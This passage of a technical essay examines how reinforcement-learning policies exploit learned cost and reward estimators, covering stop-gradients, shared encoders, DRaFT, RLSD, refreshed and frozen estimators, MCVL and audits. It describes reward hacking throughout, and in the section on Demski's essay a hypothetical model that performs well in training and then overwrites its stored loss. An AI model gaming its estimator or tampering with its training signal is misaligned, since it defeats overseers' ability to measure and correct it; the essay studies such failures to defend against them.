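∇J = Σₐ Ĉ(a, h_θ) ∇π_θ(a) + Σₐ π_θ(a) (∂Ĉ/∂h) ∇h_θ

Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, both terms are averages over the policy's own outputs:

∇J = E[Ĉ(a, h_θ) ∇log π_θ(a)] + E[(∂Ĉ/∂h) ∇h_θ]

The term with the logarithm is the score-function gradient, which uses the estimate only as a number. A step against this gradient makes outputs with low estimates more likely. A step against the term with ∇h_θ lowers the estimates of outputs the policy already produces, even if the policy's behavior doesn't change. A stop-gradient on the estimate removes the ∇h_θ term and keeps the score-function gradient.

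If the estimator's parameters are among those the policy update adjusts, they enter this formula the same way h does, and the same stop-gradient removes them.

A designer cannot delete both terms, because without the score-function gradient or an equivalent, the policy would train on reward alone.

### When the estimator depends only on the output

If the estimator takes only the policy's output as input, the ∇h_θ term is zero. The software can calculate the rest of the gradient with either a score-function gradient or a pathwise gradient. The pathwise method differentiates through the estimator to find which change in the output lowers the estimate. It writes the output as a function of θ and random noise, then uses the chain rule to differentiate the estimate with respect to the output and the output with respect to θ.

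Suppose a policy draws an action a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the cost estimate is a². The expected estimate is μ² + 1, so its slope with respect to μ is 2μ. Both methods should recover this slope.

For the pathwise gradient, write a = μ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The slope of (μ + ε)² is 2(μ + ε), which averages 2μ. For the score-function gradient, the slope of the log-probability with respect to μ is a − μ = ε, and multiplying by the estimate gives:

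(μ + ε)² ε = μ²ε + 2με² + ε³

Both ε and ε³ average zero, and ε² averages 1, so the result is again 2μ.

The two methods therefore push the policy towards the same optimum on average, but their individual samples differ a great deal. When μ = 3, the correct slope is 6. If ε is 0.5, the pathwise gradient is 7 and the score-function gradient is about 6.1. If ε is −0.5, the pathwise gradient is 5 and the score-function gradient is about −3.1, which moves μ the wrong way. The variance is 4 for the pathwise gradient and 222 for the score-function gradient, so the score-function method needs about 55 times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting the average estimate before multiplying, a standard correction, reduces the score-function variance to 82.

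The difference grows with the size of the output. Suppose a policy sets n numbers independently, each with standard normal noise, and the estimate is a weighted sum of them. One sample gives the exact pathwise gradient. With the same correction, the score-function gradient needs about n + 1 samples before its noise is as small as the gradient itself. That is 11 samples for a robot with ten controls and about 786,000 for a 512 × 512 colour image. A real image generator changes many pixels together, so the score-function gradient's disadvantage is smaller there.

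The pathwise gradient also works only if the estimator has a useful slope. If the estimate is 1 for any positive a and 0 otherwise, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the pathwise gradient is zero. The expected estimate still changes with μ, at a rate of about 0.4 when μ is 0, and the score-function gradient measures this correctly. Hard thresholds therefore don't stop a policy from exploiting an estimator by trial and error.

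When the estimator depends only on the output, detaching that output changes how noisy the updates are and which estimator errors a finite search is likely to find, but not which policy has the lowest expected estimate. Sometimes designers want the gradient to pass through the estimator, as when they train a policy directly against a classifier that predicts a secret.

### When the estimator depends on the policy's own features

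Suppose the estimate is w × a, where a is the true cost of the policy's behaviour and w is a number that the policy's network computes. At the start, w is 1 and the estimate is correct. If w falls to 0.1, the estimate falls to a tenth of what it was, even though the policy's behaviour hasn't changed.

Gradient descent prefers this change. With a true cost of 40, the slope of the estimate is 40 with respect to w and only 1 with respect to a. Take a step of size 0.01 to lower the estimate:

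| | Before | After, w attached | After, w detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| True cost a | 40.00 | 39.99 | 39.99 |
| Estimate w × a | 40.00 | 23.99 | 39.99 |

With *w* attached, one update brings the estimate under a budget of 25 but leaves the true cost almost unchanged. The multiplier then starts to fall, which weakens the pressure to reduce *a*. With *w* detached, the cost term can lower the estimate only by reducing *a*.

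The stop-gradient only prevents the cost term from changing w. If w also affects how well the policy earns reward, the reward term can still change it, which will shift the cost estimate. The shift may go in either direction because the reward update doesn't depend on the estimate. A stricter method blocks all policy gradients into the shared features, including the reward gradient, so that only the estimator's own training changes them.

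### Shared encoders in practice

In robots that learn from camera images, networks commonly share an encoder, the layers that turn an image into a short list of numbers. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an actor and a reward critic with a shared encoder on six simulated control tasks. The encoder held over 90 per cent of the agent's parameters, and they found that blocking the actor's gradients into it improved performance considerably.

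Their explanation matches the example with w. The actor's objective contains the critic's estimate, and the critic depends on the encoder, so an actor update that changes the encoder also changes the critic in the actor's objective. The encoder can learn without the actor's gradients because, in the algorithm they used, the critic's estimates determine which actions the policy should favour. Blocking those gradients slows the learning signals that reach the encoder, so they made the encoder in the critic's target network track the current encoder faster than the rest of that network tracked its counterpart.

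Other image-based methods adopted this arrangement. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), only the critic's optimiser updates the shared layers. *CCLF* (2022) also detaches the encoder during the actor's update, and trains it using the critic and a separate image-comparison objective.

The results from Yarats and colleagues are evidence about the stability and performance of reward learning. Their critic predicted reward, and they did not measure the gap between estimated and true cost. The mechanism is the same for a cost critic, but the size of the benefit may differ.

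A newer experiment stabilized training by blocking the opposite gradient, the critic's. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) had the actor and critic share a transformer. When both networks' gradients updated it, training collapsed and the gradients grew to extreme values. Blocking the critic's gradients prevented the collapse and performed about as well as using two separate transformers, with three runs per method.

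Together, the two results suggest that training is more stable when only one objective updates the shared layers. The risk of exploitation depends on which objective that is. If the actor's loss includes the estimated cost and updates the shared layers, training can still lower the estimate by changing the features, while the estimator can adjust only its remaining layers in response. The arrangement of Yarats and colleagues is therefore safer for a cost critic, even if both arrangements keep training stable.

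Separate networks avoid the choice but require more computation. They may also suit the task better, because the two networks need different features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate actor and critic representations capture different information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the critic may become inaccurate when the actor's objective dominates a shared network.

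### Following the slope of a learned reward

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which trains an image generator using the gradient of a learned score. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into an image over 50 steps. DRaFT calculates how the score depends on the finished image and passes that gradient back through the generation steps to the model's weights.

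One of the scores came from a network that predicts how attractive people will find an image. DRaFT maximised this score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method that used the score's value but not its gradient. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced only very similar, high-scoring images. Randomly switching off 95 per cent of the units in the scoring network did not prevent this. A bonus for differences between images increased variety but lowered the attractiveness score and could make the images look excessively stylised.

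Following the slope can also lead to real changes in content. When the training objective was a classifier that flags sexual content, the prompt "swimsuit" went from mostly producing people in swimsuits to producing swimsuits laid flat. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues trained the generator so that a classifier would label its picture of a mouse as a cat. The animal mostly kept its shape but gained cat-like textures, because the classifier relied too heavily on texture and following its slope exploited that weakness.

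DRaFT also shows that a stop-gradient can make optimisation against an estimator more effective. Gradients that pass back through all 50 generation steps tend to grow out of control, so Clark and colleagues tried a stop-gradient that lets them through only the last step. On a model of human preferences, the average score rose from 0.270 before training to 0.303 with the full gradient, and to 0.347 with the gradient cut to one step. Because the stop-gradient was inside the generator, the gradient of the learned score still reached the weights, with less noise.

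For another variant, they built a critic that contained the generator's own noise-removal step. They did block the gradient through that step, to keep it from interfering with the policy's training. This is the shared-feature problem again, because the policy's weights were part of its critic.

These experiments date from 2023 and use an old image model, but later results do not suggest that exploitation requires the gradient. Because text consists of discrete tokens, chatbot training usually uses a reward model's score without its gradient. The chatbot that Laidlaw and colleagues optimised for the proxy alone still ended up worse than its reference policy.

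### Whether detaching only slows exploitation

Detaching an estimator may slow exploitation without preventing it, because the policy still receives the estimate as a number and could find the same errors with enough samples. The normal-distribution example fully supports this concern for an estimator that depends only on the output.

A delay may still have some value, because training stops after a limited number of steps and some errors may occupy such a small set of outputs that random sampling never finds them. But the delay also applies to real improvements. To know whether the score-function method is safer, a researcher would have to train one policy with each method and compare their true costs when their estimated costs are equal. Clark and colleagues' speed comparison measures how quickly the learned score rises, so it does not show which method is safer.

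The objection fails when the estimator depends on the policy's own features. In the example with w, the attached gradient can reduce the estimate of any behaviour to nearly zero by changing w. After detaching, the cost term cannot update w, however many outputs the policy samples. The score-function gradient compares the estimates for different sampled values of a, but every sample in a batch uses the same w, which the current parameters determine. The stop-gradient therefore removes this failure from the cost update.

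Designers can accidentally bring back the pressure towards low cost estimates if they use the same estimator to choose between finished policies. Suppose that ten independent runs all have a true cost of 40, and that reward training leaves w with random errors of standard deviation 0.1 around its correct value of 1. The lowest w averages about 0.85, so that run appears to cost about 34. Selection favours it because its w happened to be low, even though no gradient lowered w. Scoring the finished policies with a separate estimator avoids this.

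### A stop-gradient on a privileged score

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for stop-gradients in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, which presents a method for training language models. They studied training in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives a question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a reference solution, and it assigns a probability to each token of the student's answer. They worry that the student will learn to behave as if it had seen the extra information. Their main example is a trained model that refers to a "reference solution" although its prompt contains none.

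In an earlier method, on-policy self-distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that references to the hidden solution became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20. This method already has a stop-gradient on the teacher, which alone did not prevent the leakage. The student cannot match a teacher that has more information, and updates from individual examples keep pulling it towards details of particular solutions.

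Their replacement, RLSD, uses an automatic check of the final answer to decide whether to reinforce or discourage the whole response. The teacher decides only how strongly to treat each token. If P_S(y) is the student's probability for token y and P_T(y) is the teacher's, the weight for a correct response is:

w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y)

For an incorrect response, the method inverts the fraction. A stop-gradient treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients, and the method limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2. At the start of training, the method averages this weight equally with 1, then reduces the teacher's share to zero over 50 steps.

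Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.3. In a correct response, the ratio is 1.5, which the limit cuts to 1.2, and averaging with 1 gives 1.1, so training reinforces the token 10 per cent more. In an incorrect response, the ratio is 0.67, which the limit raises to 0.8, and averaging with 1 gives 0.9, so training penalises the token 10 per cent less.

Yang and colleagues call the method leakage-free and argue that the privileged information cannot mathematically affect the direction of the updates. Their proof combines the stop-gradient with three other features: the teacher cannot reverse the sign of a token's update, the limit bounds its influence, and only tokens the student produced receive updates.

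The guarantee is narrower than its name suggests because it covers only the direction for each token, while the model's parameters move by the sum over all tokens. If two tokens have gradients of equal size at right angles, weights of 1.1 and 0.9 turn their sum by about 6 degrees compared with equal weights, so the privileged information has changed the direction of the overall update, though only slightly. The proof also shows that tokens the student could never produce get no update, but language models normally give every token some probability, so a phrase such as "the reference solution" can appear by chance in a correct answer and gain extra weight.

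The privileged information in the RLSD experiments was the correct final answer, which an answer check also uses. The model therefore also receives information about that answer through the reward, as it does in any training on correct answers. RLSD improved average accuracy on five benchmarks to 56.2 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for ordinary training with the answer check and 52.5 per cent for self-distillation, but accuracy is only indirect evidence about leakage.

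Yang and colleagues show that a stop-gradient holds the teacher constant within one update, but the update changes the weights that student and teacher share, so the next step has a different teacher. They split the change in the objective into the student's improvement and the teacher's drift, and nothing controls the sign of the drift. A cost estimator that shares weights with the policy would have the same problem. If a chatbot grades its own answers for harm under a second prompt, each update to its answers could also make the grader stricter or more lenient, even with a stop-gradient on the grade.

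### Ignoring a route and having no incentive to use it

A stop-gradient describes how a policy is updated, which does not guarantee that the trained policy will avoid using the blocked route. Abram Demski discussed this distinction in a 2019 essay, *Partial Agency*, using the example of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses the best strategy while treating the other players' strategies as fixed. If the others can predict a player's strategy, it also affects that player's payoff through their responses. The equilibrium calculation optimises the direct effect and ignores this indirect one, much as a stop-gradient lets updates flow through one input and not another.

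Demski applied the same idea to prediction. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. Ordinary supervised learning, which trains on one question at a time, penalises the worse answer. When the easier question arrives, training rewards whatever parts of the network answer it well, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. Training therefore does little to reinforce the manipulation. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits actions for their later consequences, so a policy can learn to accept a slightly worse result now in exchange for a lower cost estimate later.

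Demski also warned that making the selection process indifferent to a route does not make the resulting agents indifferent to it. In the comments, Wei Dai described a model that had learned a goal defined by the number stored as its loss. It would answer well throughout training, then overwrite that number once it became capable enough. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training should favour goals that are simple to express in terms of the model's inputs. Dai's side replied that with enough varied training, a goal defined by the stored loss would perform better than a simpler substitute. Neither side had experimental evidence. They disagreed about what kinds of goals training produces, which a stop-gradient does not determine.

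Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, offer a more formal way to look for such incentives. A causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, for its objective and for other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. For a robot with a camera-based cost estimator, part of the diagram is:

action → surroundings → camera image → estimated cost → objective

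Their test first removes any arrow that gives the agent information it does not need for its decision. The diagram then allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from that variable to the objective. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for some choice of probabilities and payoffs, so the test identifies possible problems but does not measure their strength.

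The camera image passes the test because it affects the estimated cost, which affects the objective. A stop-gradient on the estimate changes how the software calculates an update but removes none of the arrows. The robot's action still changes the image, and the image still changes the objective. Moving the camera out of reach would remove one way to control the image but leave the incentive to control it. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to take the image out of the objective, for example by using a cost from separate contact sensors. The designer would then have to protect the sensor readings instead, because they would affect the objective.

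The estimator's parameters also affect the objective. Separate networks and stop-gradients prevent the policy's update from changing those parameters directly. But if the estimator keeps learning from the robot's experience, the robot's actions can still affect the recorded data, and through them the estimator's parameters and later estimates. The theorem covers a single decision, while this indirect influence extends over many, so the theorem does not settle whether a policy will learn to use that influence. That depends partly on who chooses the estimator's training data and when the estimator learns from them.

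## Training the estimator separately from the policy

A stop-gradient keeps policy updates from changing the estimator directly. It does not settle which data the estimator learns from, when it learns, or what the designer uses its output for. "Separate training" can refer to any of these choices, and each kind of separation prevents a different failure:

| What is separate | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
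|---|---|---|
| Parameters and loss | A policy update rewrites the estimator | The policy finds errors the estimator already has |
| Data | The policy determines what the estimator learns | Nothing corrects the estimator on new behaviour |
| Timetable | The policy and the estimator chase each other's latest changes | Errors arrive later but still arrive |
| Role | An estimate that selection has made too low counts as proof of safety | The judging estimator becomes unreliable once selection uses it too |

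### Separate parameters and data

An estimator with its own parameters and loss is trained only to fit its targets. Standard cost critics are already separate in this way, but they still underestimate costs. Wu and colleagues measured severe underestimation in SAC-Lag, which trains its cost critic with a separate loss, and its policies satisfied the constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) links the bias to periods when the policy exceeds its cost budget. The error enters through the critic's targets, which include its own estimates, so blocking policy gradients does not prevent it.

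One advantage of fitting a cost model to people's labels is that its training targets do not contain its own estimates. If the labelled outputs also come from another source, such as an earlier model, the policy cannot influence what the estimator learns. But the labels may then contain no information about behaviour that only the new policy produces.

### Updating at different speeds

Most critics learn from a target network, a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the estimate for the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* moves the copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic at each update. If the critic stopped changing, the copy would take about 138 updates to close half the gap. This delay steadies training but does not remove bias. The copy eventually catches up, so in the earlier example, where the true cost is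 10, a critic with a delayed copy still settles at 3.1.

Tessler and colleagues give a formal version of different speeds for their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization. Let η₁(k) be the step size of the multiplier at update k, and η₂(k) that of the policy. They require:

Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞

Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞

η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0

The infinite sums let the multiplier and the policy move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the accumulated sampling noise die away. Because the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinks to zero, the multiplier eventually moves so slowly that the policy is in effect training against a constant penalty. The critic's step size, η₃(k), is larger than the policy's, so the policy is almost constant relative to the critic. Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k^0.6 for the critic would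 meet these conditions. After 100,000 updates, the multiplier's step size would be a tenth of the policy's, which would be a tenth of the critic's.

The proof covers the updates from fastest to slowest. The critic converges to the value of the current policy, the policy converges for the current multiplier, and then the multiplier converges. By the theorem, training reaches a policy that meets the constraint with probability 1.

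This conclusion depends on three assumptions that matter here:

- Every local minimum of the discounted cost has to satisfy the real constraint. This excludes a robot that stands in a mild hazard with worse hazards all around it. Any small change raises its cost, so it stays there, over the budget.
- The critic has to reach the correct value for each policy. Temporal-difference updates guarantee this for an exact table of values, but not for neural networks in general.
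- The environment has to supply the true cost at every step. If a learned cost model supplied it and was wrong, a fast critic would converge quickly to the wrong cost.

The experiments did not follow the theorem's ordering of learning rates. In the robot tasks, the critic's rate was half the policy's, and the multiplier's was 1/600 of the policy's. In a grid-world task, the critic's rate was again half the policy's, and the critic and policy shared every layer except the last. Learning rates are only a rough guide to how fast each part learns, because the gradients differ in size. Still, the results are better evidence for a slow multiplier than for a fast critic.

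Later theory suggests that the critic need not converge before every policy step. *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) updates the critic as little as once per policy update and reuses data from older policies. It proves that training almost surely converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order, if the initial policy meets the constraints. The paper also notes that several proofs for multiplier methods cover only an average over training or a mixture of policies, so the final policy may still violate the constraints. Its costs come from the environment, so its proof does not cover exploitation of a learned cost.

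### Frozen and refreshed estimators

When people have to supply the labels, the designer cannot update the estimator after every policy step, and instead either freezes it before policy training or refreshes it between rounds with labels for the policy's new outputs. Suppose each round of policy training widens the estimation gap by 10. With a frozen estimator, the gap is 50 after five rounds. If a refresh removes 80 per cent of the gap after each round, the gap eventually rises to 12.5 by the end of each round and falls to 2.5 after the refresh. The refreshed estimator is much more accurate than the frozen one, but it is always least accurate just before the next labels arrive.

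*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the failure of frozen reward models to this kind of shift. The reward model learns from answers by the starting language model and becomes inaccurate on answers by the trained one. According to the paper's analysis, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the starting model. The paper proposes retraining the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This raised the final reward without new labels. Reweighting cannot help with an answer style that is missing from the old data, and it may be unreliable for a rare one. If a style has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the old data and the policy now always uses it, each example needs a weight of 10,000, so one or two labels may decide the whole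 estimate.

New labels reduce exploitation, but with diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling and training, with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement. Overoptimisation, where the learned score rises at the expense of the gold-standard one, decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. The most reliable variant restarted the policy from the base model in every round. This prevented exploits learned against an old reward model from carrying over, but left the policy less room to improve.

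A frozen estimator does not always fail. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained language models with a frozen critic that predicts whether an answer is correct. In the healthy runs, which used the critic's output as a yes-or-no reward, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. When the reward was a continuous score, performance declined later in training as the policy exploited the score's remaining length bias. In one run, the policy almost stopped finishing its answers, and the critic ranked this unfamiliar output less accurately.

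When a cost has a budget, the size of the estimates matters, so a stable ranking is not enough. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes this point for policies trained on fixed datasets.

### Relearning a cost between rounds

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested a refreshed estimator in constrained training itself. Their algorithm, RLSF, repeats these steps:

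1. The current policy runs for a fixed number of episodes.
2. The algorithm shows an evaluator, who may be a person or a program, the episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states.
3. The evaluator labels each segment of an episode unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
4. A classifier learns to predict the safety of each step, treating every step as if it had its segment's label.
5. The policy trains with PPO and a multiplier. A step costs 1 if the classifier puts its probability of being safe below 50 per cent, and 0 otherwise.

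A safe step can be labelled unsafe because it shares a segment with an accident, but an unsafe step can never be labelled safe. If a safe stretch of road appears equally often in each of three unsafe segments and two safe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is 40 per cent, so it is assigned a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that the estimated cost is never below the true cost if the labels are accurate, the classifier is ideal and the data cover every state. The last condition fails whenever the changing policy enters new states. RLSF therefore groups similar states into cells and sends an episode to the evaluator for labelling when it enters enough cells that the evaluator has not yet seen.

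The table compares RLSF with PPO and a multiplier trained on the true cost. It covers five of the eleven benchmark tasks, which show the range of results. For the first three, which permit no violations, it gives the share of steps that broke the limit. The last two have a cost budget of 40 per episode.

| Task | Return, true cost | Violations or cost | Return, learned cost | Violations or cost | Episodes shown |
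|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% | 890 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% | 4,113 |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% | 4,170 |
| Point Goal | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 | 7,892 |
| Car Goal | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 | 3,867 |

The comparison disadvantages RLSF because the true-cost figures come from the best run, while the learned-cost figures are averages over six runs. Even so, training with the learned cost gave similar safety in most tasks, with a modest loss of return.

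Counting episodes underestimates the labelling required when each step needs its own label. In Point Circle, one label covered a whole episode, so 890 labels were enough. In Point Goal, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so the evaluator labelled all 1,000 steps of each episode, or about 7.9 million steps in total. The evaluator was a script with access to the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

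Updating an estimator on the policy's own behaviour also corrects underestimates of cost more readily than overestimates. If the classifier rates a dangerous area as safe, the policy goes there and the evaluator can label the result. But the policy avoids a safe area that the classifier rates as dangerous, so the evaluator never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason policies became too cautious when RLSF kept only about two rounds of feedback.

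This asymmetry favours safety, but the policy has to incur the true cost before the estimator learns about it, which is acceptable only in a simulator or another setting where failures are tolerable. RLSF also stops requesting labels for states in cells that the evaluator has already seen, so the policy can exploit any errors the classifier makes on those states.

In the same experiments, Chirra and colleagues successfully used a frozen estimator. They took the cost function learned with a simple robot, froze it, and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same task. In the Goal task, with a budget of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. They had restricted the cost function's inputs to features of the task, such as distances to obstacles, that mean the same thing for both robots.

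### One estimator to steer, another to judge

Training the policy with one estimator and evaluating it with another removes the selection bias from the evaluation. In the earlier example, ten actions all have a true cost of 1.0, and the lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.23. Suppose a second estimator has errors of the same size that are independent of the first one's. The policy chose its action because the first estimator's error was low there, but the second estimator's error is no more likely to be low for that action than for any other. The second estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 1.0, the true cost.

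Researchers measure exploitation by comparing the score from the reward model used in training with the score from a held-out one. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as the degree of overoptimisation.

The second estimate is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first estimate's errors. Two networks trained on the same labels will share many errors. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate averages 0.62, so it reveals only half of the gap. A delayed copy of the first estimator is a poor check because it has almost the same errors.

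Using the second estimator for selection also makes it unreliable. If the policy minimises the average of the two independent estimates, both of them average 0.46 at the chosen action. They underestimate the true cost by less than a single estimator would, but both are now biased. Selection can also happen outside the training algorithm, for example if the designer uses the second estimator only as a final test with a limit of 0.5 and retrains whenever a policy fails. If every policy has a true cost of 1.0 and the errors are independent across attempts, the risk of a false pass within ten attempts is 82 per cent, the same as for the ten actions.

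### Setting the multiplier from measured costs

Where the environment records the true cost, the designer can set the multiplier from that record and use the critic only to guide policy updates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* takes this approach in Safe SLAC, an algorithm that trains simulated robots from camera images. Earlier work had set the multiplier from the critic's average prediction over stored states. That rule failed in the Safe SLAC experiments because the critic was biased, and standard corrections for the bias did not help. The paper attributes the bias to the robots' limited view of their surroundings, the use of data from older policies, and training targets that depend heavily on the critic's own estimates. It describes the failure but gives no measurements comparing the two methods.

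Suppose the budget is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the critic's estimate is 18. Updating λ with the measured cost raises it, while updating it with the critic's estimate would lower it.

Part of such a gap can come from discounting. The budget applies to the plain sum of costs, while the Safe SLAC critic predicts a sum discounted by a factor of 0.995 per decision. If a cost of 40 is spread evenly over an episode of 500 decisions, a perfect critic predicts only about 15 at the start. Measuring the undiscounted cost of each episode avoids both this mismatch and the critic's errors.

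Safe SLAC was run three times on each of six Safety Gym tasks and reached a safe policy in nearly all of them. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, whose average cost ended slightly over the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made that robot considerably safer but reduced its reward. The policies were evaluated on separate episodes that were never used to adjust the policy or the multiplier.

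Measured costs are also noisy, but the noise is new in each episode, so the policy cannot learn to exploit it as it can a critic's persistent error. But the actor still relies on the critic to find safer actions. Because λ multiplies the critic's estimate, a larger λ adds no penalty for a kind of hazard to which the critic assigns zero cost. λ can keep rising, and the robot will give up reward to avoid the hazards the critic detects while still hitting the one the critic misses.

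### Screening experience before training

An estimator can also filter the experience the policy learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces such a method, MCVL, for learned rewards. MCVL first fits a reward model and a critic to data without reward hacking. When the reward for a new step differs noticeably from the model's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without it. It then runs both policies and scores them with the current reward model and critic, which it freezes during the comparison. It adds the new step to the training data only if including it does not lower the score.

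In one gridworld used to test MCVL, an agent earns a point whenever it pushes a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points. An ordinary agent learns to visit that cell repeatedly, pushing the box down on the way. MCVL's evaluator was trained on a version without the fault. The copy of the agent trained on the 5-point step returns to the faulty cell and pushes the box down, so it gets a lower score and MCVL discards the step. In another version, the bonus does not interfere with the task, and MCVL accepts it.

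The guarantee is simple to derive. Suppose the evaluator's score Ĵ is within ε of the true return J for both copies. If MCVL admits the step, then:

J(with) ≥ Ĵ(with) − ε ≥ Ĵ(without) − ε ≥ J(without) − 2ε

Admitting a step can therefore reduce the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The bound applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could add up. It also requires the evaluator to be accurate on the policies it compares, which it is not when a policy exploits its errors.

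Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots with added faults, using ten runs per task. The ordinary agents exploited the faults. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

They also froze the reward model after its initial training, removed the screening and let the policy train on the model's predictions. This method matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. It collapsed in a gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes absent, where nine of ten runs scored below the true-reward agent's worst run. In one robot run, the policy drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. A frozen estimator can be enough if its training data captured the goal, but a failure in one run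 out of ten is serious when the estimator is used to enforce a safety limit.

MCVL's success depended on what its evaluator had learned and could observe. In a version of the tomato garden, where a bucket makes every tomato appear watered, the method worked only when it scored policies using a model of the garden's real state. Showing ten supervisors on screen instead of one made its rejections less reliable, although this changed only the task's appearance. If the initial evaluator already rewards a bad behaviour, MCVL will accept that behaviour. A version for costs could screen out steps that lead to policies with a higher estimated cost, but these experiments used rewards and had no budget.

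### When the true cost is hard to measure

Designers use estimators because they cannot measure the true cost of every output, but people can often judge a small sample. A sample is enough for some uses of measured costs, so a rule that requires them can still help.

Suppose the estimated cost averages 18 over thousands of episodes. Auditors examine 50 episodes chosen at random and find that the true cost exceeds the estimate by 22 on average. The corrected average is 18 + 22 = 40. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 30/√50, or about 4, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 32 to 48. The whole interval is above a budget of 25, so 50 audits are enough to move the multiplier in the right direction. The correction works no matter how biased the estimator is, although a more accurate estimator needs fewer audits.

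Auditors have to measure the estimator's error on a random sample of the current policy's episodes. If they examine only outputs with high estimates, they will miss harmful outputs with low ones. Samples that target unfamiliar episodes are more useful for retraining, since Chirra and colleagues found that their classifier was less accurate on such episodes. A designer with a fixed number of labels therefore has to divide them between measuring the error and reducing it.

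Sparse audits cannot replace the estimator as a guide for the policy. Fifty totals can show that the policy is over its budget, but not which of its many thousands of actions are responsible. Sparse audits are also weak evidence about rare harm. If 300 random outputs are all harmless, we can rule out only harm rates above about 1 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests, which can target rare failures directly, as well as held-out human judgements.

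Auditors also cannot correct an error that they share with the estimator. If both overlook harm in technical language, the auditors' labels will confirm the estimator's mistake. A person may also be unable to tell whether the policy's messages reveal a secret, so an audit for leaked secrets has to train a new classifier on the policy's latest messages and test whether it can recover the secret.

After using audited outputs to measure the gap, the designer can add them to the estimator's training data. The next measurement then needs new outputs, because the estimator will be unusually accurate on those it was trained on.

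## Estimators that err on the side of high cost

New labels correct a cost estimator only after the policy has found its errors. A pessimistic estimator limits the damage in the meantime because it is biased towards high costs wherever it is uncertain, so an action gets a low estimate only if the data support one. Optimising the policy still pulls the estimate down, but from a higher starting point.

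### The higher of two cost estimates

The technique began as a fix for overestimated rewards. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that actor-critic algorithms overestimate rewards even though they adjust the policy gradually and never take an explicit maximum over actions. On two simulated walking tasks, the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return over 1,000 episodes. Using a delayed copy of the critic as a second estimate barely helped, because the policy changes so slowly that the copy and the original nearly agree.

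Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and puts the lower estimate in the target for both:

y = r + γ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′))

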